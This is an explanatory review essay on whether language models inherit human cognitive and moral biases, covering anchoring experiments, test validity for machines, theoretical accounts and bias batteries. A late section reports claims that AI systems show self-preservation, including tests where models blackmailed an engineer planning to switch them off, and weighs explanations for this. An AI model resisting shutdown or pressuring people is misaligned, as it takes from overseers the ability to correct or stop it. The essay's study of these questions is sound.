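# Human biases in language models and the validity of psychological tests for machines

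## Basic ideas about biases, language models and psychological tests

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by predicting text that people wrote. That text contains human knowledge and human mistakes, so psychologists and computer scientists have asked whether models pick up people's errors of judgement and moral inclinations. One way to find out is to give models the experiments and questionnaires that psychologists give to people. However, a test that measures something in a person may measure something else, or nothing, in a machine.

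### One question in two versions

*Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) opens with a typical question about a river. Suppose an experimenter asks some people how long the Rio Grande is, and asks others first whether it is longer or shorter than 5,000 miles and then how long it is. The true length is 1,885 miles, and the 5,000 has no bearing on it. If people are assigned to the two versions at random, both groups should know about equally much about rivers, so if those who saw the number give a clearly higher average estimate, the number caused the difference. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. A single answer can't reveal it, since someone who guesses 3,000 miles may just be bad at geography.

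In a classic demonstration of anchoring from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Rewards for accuracy did not shrink the effect. The experiment compared a low number with a high one, so it did not measure how far either number moved people from the guess they would have made unaided. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) added a calibration group that answered without any anchor. They set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates, which gave them a common scale for questions on topics as different as rivers and births.

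Language models show anchoring-like shifts too, according to the earlier experiments that *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous collection of text and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole collection, where xₜ is the token at position t. The penalty is large wherever the model gave a low probability to what the author wrote, whether or not the author was right.

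A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given the question about the Rio Grande, it may continue with an answer or with four more quiz questions, because web pages contain both. Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests with suitable responses. In learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training then makes the kind they prefer more likely. Reasoning training rewards the model for reaching correct results after writing out intermediate steps. Post-training also gives the model a default persona, a character it adopts, though a prompt can ask for a different one. Anyone who tests a commercial chatbot is therefore testing the combined result of several kinds of training.

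To turn the probabilities into words, the program draws a token at random according to its probability. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.8 and "yes" 0.2, it will answer "no" 80% of the time at temperature 1, about 94% at temperature 0.5, about 67% at temperature 2, and always when the temperature is close to zero.

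Sampling temperature matters for the statistics because a hundred answers at temperature zero are in effect one answer repeated a hundred times. Even at a higher temperature, they are draws from one distribution, not the opinions of a hundred people. Researchers often cannot check the setting. Jhang (2026) notes in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that the providers' sampling controls were not fully observable for most of the models tested.

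### What makes a shift a bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by a feature that a stated norm of reasoning says should not matter. The norm is easy to overlook because in the river example it is so obvious. Jhang's experiment brings it into view by giving models identical numbers under two descriptions. One prompt presented the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, the other as a figure from a reliable reference source. The high number was always 1.5 times the true value and the low number the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang then computed an index, adapted from Jacowitz and Kahneman:

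index = (ln E_high − ln E_low) / (ln A_high − ln A_low)

Here A stands for the anchors and E for the estimates that followed them. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference to the estimates, and 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the Rio Grande, the anchors would be about 2,828 and 1,257 miles, and estimates of 2,000 and 1,800 miles would give an index of 0.13.

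The shift alone does not show whether there is a bias. An index reliably above zero is an error if the number came from a random generator, but it may be reasonable if the number came from a reference work, since anyone who is unsure should pay attention to a reliable source. Jhang adds that a model with the exact answer may reasonably ignore the number from either source.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large average anchoring effect in people, a little over 0.8 standard deviations, but evidence of smaller or even null effects when the anchor is a random number. Anchoring thus seems to be weakest where the case for calling it an error is strongest. Some of the average effect may come from people who took the experimenter's number as a hint, which is not obviously a mistake.

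Probability theory provides firmer norms. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some subjects learned that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others learned the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone is an engineer equal the odds in the group multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. The sketch is the same in both conditions, so its strength cancels out, and the odds should differ by a factor of (7/3) ÷ (3/7), or about 5.44. The subjects gave nearly the same answers in both conditions. This error is called base-rate neglect, and the experimenters could detect it without knowing the right answer for any sketch.

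Moral bias is likewise a systematic shift in moral judgement caused by a feature that should be irrelevant under a stated moral standard. But moral standards are much more contested than Bayes' rule. Suppose one doctor gives an injection knowing that it will kill the patient, and another withholds an injection knowing that the patient will die without it. Someone who condemns the first doctor more harshly shows omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. This is a bias only under a standard that counts outcomes alone. Many moral philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, and on their view the harsher verdict is correct. However, hardly any moral theory treats the order in which two dilemmas appear as relevant, so a verdict that changes with the order is hard to defend.

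A response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one option label regardless of the question's content, and it can be mistaken for a bias in judgement. If the mistaken option always comes first, a model that favours first options will seem to reason badly, and swapping the options will reveal the preference. Wording can make the two kinds of bias hard to separate. *Ok Google*, a study of virtual assistants as a tool for collecting psychological data, describes an old survey experiment on public speeches against democracy. When asked whether the United States should forbid them, 62% of respondents said no, but when asked whether it should allow them, only 46% said yes. The gap could come from a general leaning towards "no" or from a feeling that "forbid" is a harsh word, which affects how people judge the policy, and one pair of questions is not enough to determine which.

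A social stereotype is a belief about a group of people, which makes it different from a reasoning error. Tversky and Kahneman's "Steve" is shy, helpful and tidy, and people readily judge him a likely librarian. The stereotype is the belief that librarians are like that, and the reasoning error is ignoring that farmers greatly outnumber librarians. A person could hold the stereotype and still avoid the error by taking those numbers into account. The error can also occur when no social group is involved, as in one of Jhang's base-rate tasks. If 1% of cases are positive, and a test detects 90% of those but also flags 10% of the rest, then a flagged case is positive only 8.33% of the time. Anyone who answers 90% has neglected the base rate.

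### Where a human-like error could come from

A model whose estimates follow an irrelevant number, as people's do, may have learned to do this from human writing. If people's written estimates tend to stay near a figure mentioned earlier, a model that predicts their writing well will reproduce the tendency.

Post-training could also have added the error. People who rate answers may prefer responses that go along with a figure in the question, and training on their ratings would strengthen that habit. However, finding more bias after post-training than before does not prove this. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that later training may only reveal biases that pretraining had already created. It proposes training different base models on the same instruction data, and the same base model on different instruction data. Biases that vary with the instruction data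 would suggest that instruction tuning caused them, while biases that vary with the base model would suggest that pretraining did.

The remaining explanation is that some tasks tend to produce a particular mistake in anything that attempts them with limited resources, whether or not it learned from people. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there, but not far enough. A machine trained on no human text might do the same if it had to stop early.

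There is some evidence of this kind for language models. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) had models interpret sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" while also doing calculations. With the added task, models relied more on plausibility and less on grammar, a strategy psychologists also find in people with limited cognitive resources. The training text was the same with and without the calculations, so simple copying does not easily explain the change. Copying may still have supplied the knowledge that bartenders blend cocktails.

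We can't tell from a model's close resemblance to people whether it shares their mechanisms or only imitates their answers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people and models on everyday reasoning and finds that they make similar mistakes. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, the answers of one model, gemma-4-12b, correlated with individual participants' answers as strongly as the participants' answers correlated with each other. The paper's title attributes this to shared mechanisms, but a model that imitated people well enough would produce the same correlations.

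Resemblance also comes in degrees. Human-likeness is how well a model's answers match or predict those of human participants, whether or not the answers are correct. It requires more than a shift in the same direction. *CogBattery* (2026) ran 54 models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and found that models could show effects in the same direction as people's while making different errors. The three explanations can also be true together, for instance when post-training amplifies a habit that the model first learned from text.

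People and models can know about a bias and still show it. Tversky and Kahneman found that people with extensive training in statistics still neglected base rates when they judged intuitively. Likewise, a model can define anchoring correctly, because its training text contains many definitions, and then give an estimate that follows the anchor. In principle, a model may also solve a famous puzzle because the solution is widely available online, but fail on a new version. It might even give the typical wrong answer because textbooks report it. New questions reduce the risk that a model is repeating published answers, and Jhang wrote new character sketches for this family of puzzles.

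### From a questionnaire item to a trait

Experiments on bias usually concern averages, whereas personality and intelligence tests are also meant to tell us something about the individual who took them. For example, a personality test may include the item "I feel comfortable around people", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The psychologist uses the answer to learn about extraversion, which is a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Extraversion is also a trait, meaning a stable disposition that is inferred from behaviour and differs between individuals. Amnesia, one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples of a construct, is not a trait because it can pass in a day.

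Questionnaires often include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait, such as "I am introverted" in a test of extraversion. If answers run from 1 to 5, the scorer subtracts the answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6, so "strongly disagree" counts as 5. A consistent extravert then scores high on both regular and reverse-keyed items. Someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 5 on the regular items and 1 on the reverse-keyed ones, and this gap reveals the response bias.

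Reliability is how consistent a test's scores are across items, occasions or wordings. If a person ticks 5 on Monday and 2 on Thursday, and little has happened in between, the item is a poor guide to a lasting disposition. Anchoring is a large effect on average, but individual differences in susceptibility to it are hard to measure reliably. Röseler and colleagues collected 41 studies with 9,825 participants and correlated people's susceptibility on one question with their susceptibility on another. The mean correlation was .126, and only 33 of the 146 correlations exceeded .3, a common threshold for reliable measurement. Knowing how far the 5,000-mile anchor pulled someone's estimate is almost no help in predicting how they will respond to an anchor for the number of babies born each day. A claim like "this model is prone to anchoring" calls for the same caution when it rests on a handful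 of questions.

Validity is how far evidence supports a given interpretation of a test score, although psychologists disagree about what validity is. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Suppose the scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims. Ambition then looks unlikely, and the anxiety interpretation looks fairly safe. Its support comes from the whole pattern of results, including the weak relation with vocational aims. All of the evidence in this example concerns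 people.

Whether such evidence carries over to another population depends on measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the trait in the same way in both populations, so their scores can be compared. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, illustrate it with Boston and San Francisco. Equally extraverted people in the two cities should be equally likely to tick "agree" on a test item. Formally, F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), which means that once we know the trait level w, the distribution of answers x does not depend on the group v. If San Franciscans took "comfortable around people" to be about crowded trains, a lower score there would not show that they were less outgoing.

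The comparison gets harder when a language model takes the place of San Francisco. The definition assumes that everyone in both populations has the trait, but whether a model has it is part of what we want to find out. It is also unclear what the population is. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a whole population from which each prompt draws a member. This matters in practice because the usual checks on a test need respondents who differ from one another. Without assigned personas, the models' answers varied too little for those checks, even at higher temperatures. Researchers often get round this by telling the model to answer as, say, an introvert or someone who loves to hike. Nobody has established how such an instruction affects the validity of a personality test, even when the respondent is a person.

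## Theoretical arguments on whether copying human text passes on human biases

There is a simple, mostly arithmetic argument that training on human text should give a model human biases. It starts from the loss that pretraining minimises.

### The argument from log loss

Training minimises the loss, which is −log p for a token with predicted probability p. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) shows that, for a model flexible enough to represent any function of its input, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. For example, if seven in ten occurrences of a passage continue with the same word, the best probability for that word is 0.7.

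Another way to see this is to split the loss into two parts:

average loss = H(data) + D(data ‖ model)

H is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same loss, describes H as the lowest loss any model can reach. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the data and is zero only when they match. Minimising the loss therefore amounts to minimising D, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out.

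In some contexts, people often make a particular error. If their writing contains the error just as often, the best predictor of that writing assigns the error a probability equal to that rate. If training brings a model close to the best predictor, and the program samples answers from the model's probabilities, the model will make the error about as often as people do.

Suppose that a question about a river mentions a misleading figure, and that 70% of the people who answer it in writing give the same anchored answer while 30% give the correct one. A model that matches these frequencies has an average loss of

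−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 nats

where a nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms. A model that puts 99% on the correct answer and 1% on the anchored one has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.01 − 0.3 ln 0.99 ≈ 3.23 nats

This is more than five times as much, and almost all of it comes from cases where the writer gave the answer the model had nearly ruled out. So even if the model's parameters encode the river's true length, training pushes its answers back towards the error.

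Real models only approximate the best solution, and even that solution is not much help for most prompts. A fifty-word passage may occur only once in the training data, in which case the word that followed it has a frequency of 100%. A new question may not occur at all. The model then has to generalise from similar passages, and the training loss doesn't determine how. The argument is therefore most convincing for errors that people make repeatedly in writing, in similar contexts.

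### How decoding can enlarge or remove an error

At a sampling temperature of 1, the model in the example gives the anchored answer 70% of the time, the same rate as the human writers. At a temperature close to zero, it gives that answer every time. If only 40% of the writers had made the mistake, the model would never make it at a temperature close to zero.

*Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model can outperform the expert who produced its training data if the temperature is low enough. In the simplest case, the expert gives the best answer except when, with some fixed probability, they pick one at random. If they pick at random from ten possible answers half the time, the best answer appears 55% of the time and each of the others 5%. A model that has learned these frequencies and always chooses the most likely answer is right every time.

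This works only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated, a condition that *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states explicitly. Biases don't meet that condition, because an anchor pulls most people in the same direction, while random slips scatter over many wrong answers. A model at temperature zero could therefore make fewer mistakes overall than people and still be more biased.

The jump from 70% to 100% also depends on the anchored answers being identical. If 30% of the writers give exactly 1,885 miles and the other 70% are spread over dozens of larger figures, the correct answer is the most likely single answer. But language models pick one token at a time. If the model writes numbers digit by digit and most of the anchored estimates start with a 3, it will pick "3" first and can no longer give the correct answer.

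### Text as a record of what people do

The weakest premise is probably that errors occur as often in text as in people. Someone writing about the Rio Grande can look up its length, and an editor may correct the figure later, whereas participants in an anchoring experiment have to estimate it without help. Many anchors are also never written down. A seller may set the price of a house after hearing what the neighbours got, but the advertisement contains only the price, so a model can't learn the connection from it. Textbooks on judgement do give both the anchor and the estimate, but they also explain why the estimate is wrong.

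This suggests that text may understate people's errors of estimation. Moral opinions are probably different, because people write about them at length and cannot look up the answers in a reference work. But the people who argue about morality online may not be typical.

The corpus also mixes many kinds of writer, and a model has to distinguish them to predict the text well. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model can infer properties of a text's likely writer and use them to predict the next word. Extending the river example shows why training encourages this. Suppose that 80% of the answers come from casual forum posts, of which 85% are anchored, and 20% come from reference works, of which 10% are anchored. The overall rate is still 70%. A model that can't distinguish the two sources has a loss of at least 0.61 nats, while one that can may reduce it to about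 0.40. The better model gives the anchored answer a probability of 0.85 in forum posts and 0.10 in reference works, rather than 0.70 in both.

So the prompt matters a great deal. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells the story of a user who got a stupid answer from GPT, asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and got a smart one. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the calculation. This dependence on the prompt makes the inheritance argument less useful for predicting the results of psychology experiments, because the text of a classic experiment might suggest either a hurried participant or a textbook author about to reveal the solution.

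### Models as players of roles

The role-play view explains models' behavior mainly by this dependence on context. A chatbot's developers usually put a description of a helpful assistant before the conversation, where the user can't see it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the model then continues the text as a character fitting that description would, and that the conversation keeps modifying the character.

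Shanahan and colleagues add that the model's character is not fixed in advance, and they use the game of 20 questions as an illustration. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot only generates answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. They say that the possible objects exist in "superposition", meaning a probability distribution over them, and they think the same is true of possible characters.

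Part of this vocabulary comes from *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Janus calls a model that learns by prediction a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. Simulacra can have goals even if the simulator has none, much as people have goals although the laws of physics that apply to them do not.

On this view, an anchored answer is evidence about the character that the prompt has produced. Shanahan and colleagues give the related example of a model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup. It may claim that France are the champions, as a well-informed person would have said in 2018. A well-informed character could also show anchoring, since even statisticians neglect base rates when they judge intuitively. Prompting a model to answer as an expert therefore does not guarantee unbiased answers.

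Shanahan and colleagues focus on base models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to commercial assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why assistants often appear frustrated when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to. It also allows for stable biases, because the same character appears across conversations.

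The role-play view is hard to test because, for almost any answer a model gives, we can think of a character who would have said it. It becomes testable only if we specify the character beforehand, for instance by predicting that a prompt written in the style of an actuarial report will produce less base-rate neglect than the same problem in a forum post.

### Errors that come from the prediction task

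Some errors may come from the task of predicting text and have no counterpart in what the human writers did. People who mention their own birthday remember it, whereas a model has to predict the date. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compare such errors with human back pain, which some biologists attribute to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. They predict that models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is probable text. Both effects should appear even when a simple procedure always gives the right answer. They expect the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

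One of their tests uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers. A shift of 2 is no harder, but it is about 60 times rarer in Internet text, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much worse at it. To vary how probable the answers were, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some words with improbable ones, and shuffled the words in the altered sentences. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but 13% of the shuffled ones. Some wrong answers were still fluent, such as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" for a message in a rare cipher that should have become "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

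Their explanation uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

If the cipher is known perfectly, only one sentence could have produced the coded message, so how common that sentence is doesn't matter. With imperfect knowledge, several candidates remain. Suppose the coded letters fit the correct sentence nine times better than a rival, but the rival is a hundred times more common in ordinary text. The odds are then 9 to 100, and the correct sentence has a probability of about 8%. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models carry out this calculation, only that their behaviour should look as if they did.

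This error is quite unlike those in the psychology of judgement. We would expect a person who can decode one message to be able to decode others with the same method. The model also gives too much weight to what is common, whereas people who neglect base rates give it too little. But human habits can still have an indirect influence. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one list, but it also answered 30 for a list of 29. The number 30 appears much more often in text than 29, perhaps because people like round numbers, and this harmless preference led the model to miscount.

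The experiments used models from 2023 and plain prompts that did not ask for intermediate steps, so they are weak evidence of how well current models decode ciphers. But the claim is about which tasks are harder, so a high score would not refute it. A model that still made errors on such tasks, but equally often for probable and improbable answers, would be evidence against it.

### Errors that come from limited resources

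McCoy and colleagues borrow their framework from the psychologist John Anderson, who characterised the problem a mind solves by its goal, environment and computational limits. Their predictions rely mostly on the goal and the environment. The resource-rational account emphasises the limits, treating many biases as sensible shortcuts for a reasoner with little time, memory or computing power.

Anchoring shows how this could work. Someone estimating a length might start from the figure in the question and move towards the 2,000 miles their memory suggests. Each moment of thought halves the remaining distance, and they stop when another step would improve the estimate by less than 500 miles, because the effort is then no longer worth it. Starting from 5,000, they move to 3,500 and stop at 2,750. Starting from 500, they stop at 1,250. The stopping rule is reasonable, but the irrelevant starting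 figure makes the two estimates differ by 1,500 miles.

Language models have limits too. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if it has to answer at once, it can't keep adjusting its answer. But it can draw on far more text than any person has read. We should expect people and models to share a shortcut only where a similar limit constrains both. The earlier finding that models rely more on plausibility when they also have to calculate fits this account.

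A critic could reply that one can invent a penalty that makes any error look optimal, and McCoy and colleagues themselves warn that explanations based on a system's goals can be incomplete or misleading. I think the account is still useful if researchers set the penalty independently. For example, they could vary how many intermediate steps a model may write and predict in advance how much the anchor's influence will shrink.

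### Whether models also copy goals

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believes that imitation may pass on human goals as well as errors. He told CNN (2023) that a system that imitates human text will end up with goals similar to those of its writers, because they wrote with purposes. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to the US Senate, says more cautiously that models "may absorb all-too-human goals", and that we cannot determine what these are or when they might become active. He later told the journalist Amitabh Sinha, in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, that AI systems are acquiring such objectives "for themselves". This matters because a model that has only learned that people want to stay alive could help them do so, whereas one that has copied the desire would try to keep itself running.

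*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, an online post, suggests that a model trained to predict human decisions may learn to plan. Human decisions come from planning, and the simplest way for a flexible model to reproduce the decisions may be to reproduce the planning. But the copy will not be exact. For example, a person may plan only for a limited period, and a model that did not copy this limit could pursue its goals in ways that nobody in the data would.

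Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also regard advanced AI as extremely dangerous, reject the idea that learning to predict people makes a model like them. On their book's website, *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* describes an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She can do this without getting drunk, and drunkenness would make her confuse one customer with another and predict less accurately, so training for accuracy would work against it. They expect the process that produces the imitation to be quite unlike a human mind. The same reasoning applies to biases, because we can predict that a number will sway someone without being swayed ourselves.

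I find this a convincing objection to the claim that a predictor must share the inner states of the people it predicts, but it is much weaker support for the claim that a chatbot's behaviour will be free of human goals or biases. Developers use the model's predictions as the chatbot's answers and actions, so if the model predicts that the character would send an email, the chatbot sends it. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one then begins to look moot. Similarly, the researcher in an anchoring experiment records the character's estimate, regardless of what produced it.

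Russell now says "we know for a fact" that AI systems have a strong instinct for self-preservation, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. He cited tests in which they blackmailed an engineer who was going to switch them off. But there are other explanations of such tests. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that science fiction is full of AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, and that a suitable prompt will lead a model to play one. Learning to complete tasks could also lead a system to avoid being switched off, even if its training text never mentioned fear of death.

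In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute the arguments that an advanced system that imitates humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Their conclusion is compatible with Russell's premise that imitation transmits goals, since an accurate imitation would also transmit the limits of human conduct. The conclusion is less reassuring about systems that developers have further trained to succeed at tasks.

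### What the accounts predict

| Account | Base models | Post-trained models | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (log loss) | Errors about as frequent as in similar text | The same errors, unless later training works against them | No firm prediction, since it depends on how the model generalises |
| Role-play | Errors that change with the writer the prompt suggests | Errors typical of the assistant character, until a prompt changes it | Errors the character would plausibly make |
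| Prediction task | Answers that lean towards common text | The same leaning, possibly weaker | More errors than on common tasks of equal difficulty |
| Limited resources | Human-like shortcuts where the limits are similar | Fewer errors when the model writes out intermediate steps | The same shortcuts, even with no human examples to copy |

The predictions for post-trained models are the least certain. *Know When You're Wrong* notes that instruction tuning usually minimises the same loss as pretraining. The copying argument therefore applies to instruction tuning too, except that the model copies the people who wrote the example answers instead of writers on the web. The argument does not apply to training that rewards correct results, and human feedback may introduce biases of its own. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that next-word prediction shapes a model more than instruction tuning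 does because it takes up much more of the training, but they leave the analysis of instruction tuning to future work.

Unfamiliar tasks distinguish the accounts better. A researcher could invent a quantity that nobody has written about, explain how to calculate it, and mention an irrelevant number. If the model's estimates shift towards that number, the model may have learned a general habit from human text, or it may have stopped calculating too early. If limited computation is the cause, giving the model more room for intermediate steps should reduce the effect. If the size of the effect depends mainly on who seems to be writing, that is evidence for role-play. If the estimates drift towards figures that are common in text, regardless of the irrelevant number, the model is making the kind of error that McCoy and colleagues describe, and calling it anchoring would be misleading.

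## Experiments from the psychology of judgement, given to models

### Pairs of prompts and a signed score

In the river experiment, different people answered the two versions of the question. A researcher can give both versions to the same model in separate conversations, because nothing carries over between them. The version with the irrelevant feature is the treatment, and the other is the control.

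Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) give an example of a test for anchoring in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. The model plays a marketing manager who has to decide how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service package. It picks one of 11 options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version differs from the control only in first asking whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

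Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, turns the answers to such a pair into a signed bias score:

s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average positions of the chosen options in the treatment and the control, and n is the number of options. k is +1 if the bias would move people towards higher-numbered options and −1 if towards lower ones. The largest possible shift is n − 1, so s lies between −1 and 1.

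Suppose the model answers each version ten times. Its average choice is option 5.0 (40% of the budget) in the control and option 6.6 (56%) in the treatment. The anchor of 87% should pull people upwards, so k is +1 and s is 1.6/10, or 0.16. If the extra question had mentioned 12% instead and the average had fallen to option 3.4, k would be −1 and s would again be 0.16. A negative score would mean that the answers had moved away from the anchor.

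Malberg and colleagues use a related formula. In its simplest form, it divides the shift by the larger of the two answers instead of by the length of the scale, so we can't directly compare scores from the two studies. For example, a shift from 5.0 to 6.6 scores 1.6/6.6, or 0.24.

### Early results

In 2023, Binz and Schulz published a study of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They tested it on classic vignettes, the short written scenarios psychologists use to study judgement. According to Kraishan's summary, GPT-3 made several human-like errors. Jhang reports that one was the Linda fallacy. In this test, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second description, as GPT-3 did, but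 it can't be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested language models on logic, where an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the argument is about. People often accept an argument like "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they know the conclusion is true, although the premises don't establish it. The models showed similar content effects, reasoning better when the logically correct answer agreed with common knowledge.

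This study also tested people, which was unusual. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) lists 15 earlier studies of bias in models, only two of which had their own human participants. Most of the others compared the models with published findings. That comparison can be misleading when the researchers changed the wording or the answer options, because nobody knows how people would respond to the new version.

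In 2023, researchers in cultural evolution tested ChatGPT with a different method, the transmission chain. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on, which shows what kind of content survives. In five preregistered experiments, ChatGPT favoured the same content as people do: negative, social or threatening information, details that fit gender stereotypes, and biologically strange ideas. A preference for passing on such content need not involve any error of judgement.

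Also in 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues reported that some human-like errors had appeared in GPT models and later disappeared. They gave successive models problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. As Kraishan describes the results, these intuitive errors weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. If other biases had also faded, they would have been a problem only in early models.

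### Broad batteries

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and earlier for 30 biases. From a published chart of 188 biases, they chose those that management research mentions most often and that they could test in a model. They wrote a pair of templates for each bias, and GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 management scenarios, which produced 30,000 pairs of prompts. They checked 300 pairs by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

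Most of the biases ran in the same direction as in humans. The average score was 0.41 for framing, where the choice depends on how the prompt describes the same outcomes. It was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. But scores varied a lot between models. On anchoring, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.67 and WizardLM-2 7B scored −0.05.

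The models showed a clearly negative status quo bias, meaning they tended to prefer change. Horton's experiments had found a preference for the status quo. Jhang notes that prompts in earlier studies often combined the label "status quo" with a preselected default and a hint that someone endorsed it, so the two sets of experiments may have measured different things.

A model can score near zero without reasoning well. The smallest Llama model had unusually low scores, but it also failed to choose any option in a third of the cases. Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose at random, and its signed scores averaged about zero because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. Its average absolute score, which ignores the sign, was 0.54, higher than that of any of the 20 models. Absolute scores therefore mix bias with randomness unless the researcher first averages over many answers.

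The test for loss aversion can mistake a sound choice for a bias. The model chooses between a sure gain of a and a coin toss that either pays λa or loses a, where λ is greater than 2. Malberg and colleagues interpret a consistent preference for the sure gain as loss aversion because they take the gamble to be worth more on average. But the gamble's average value is (λ − 1)a/2, which exceeds a only if λ is greater than 3. If λ is 2.5, the gamble is worth 0.75a, so a model that takes the sure gain has chosen the better option. Even when λ is well above 3, a general dislike of risk could explain the same choice.

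*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases, using 220 scenario templates that people wrote for the study. In one illustration, a patient must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. Although 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive, the second may sound better. The share of biased answers across all eight biases ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen model.

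Knipper and colleagues found that larger models generally gave fewer biased answers, with most of the improvement coming below 32 billion parameters, whereas Malberg and colleagues had found no clear relation between bias and size. The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Knipper and colleagues counted biased answers to a single version of each scenario, without a control. If one of three options counts as biased, a model that picks at random will give biased answers a third of the time, so a small model that doesn't understand the question will look biased. On a signed score, its random choices would average out.

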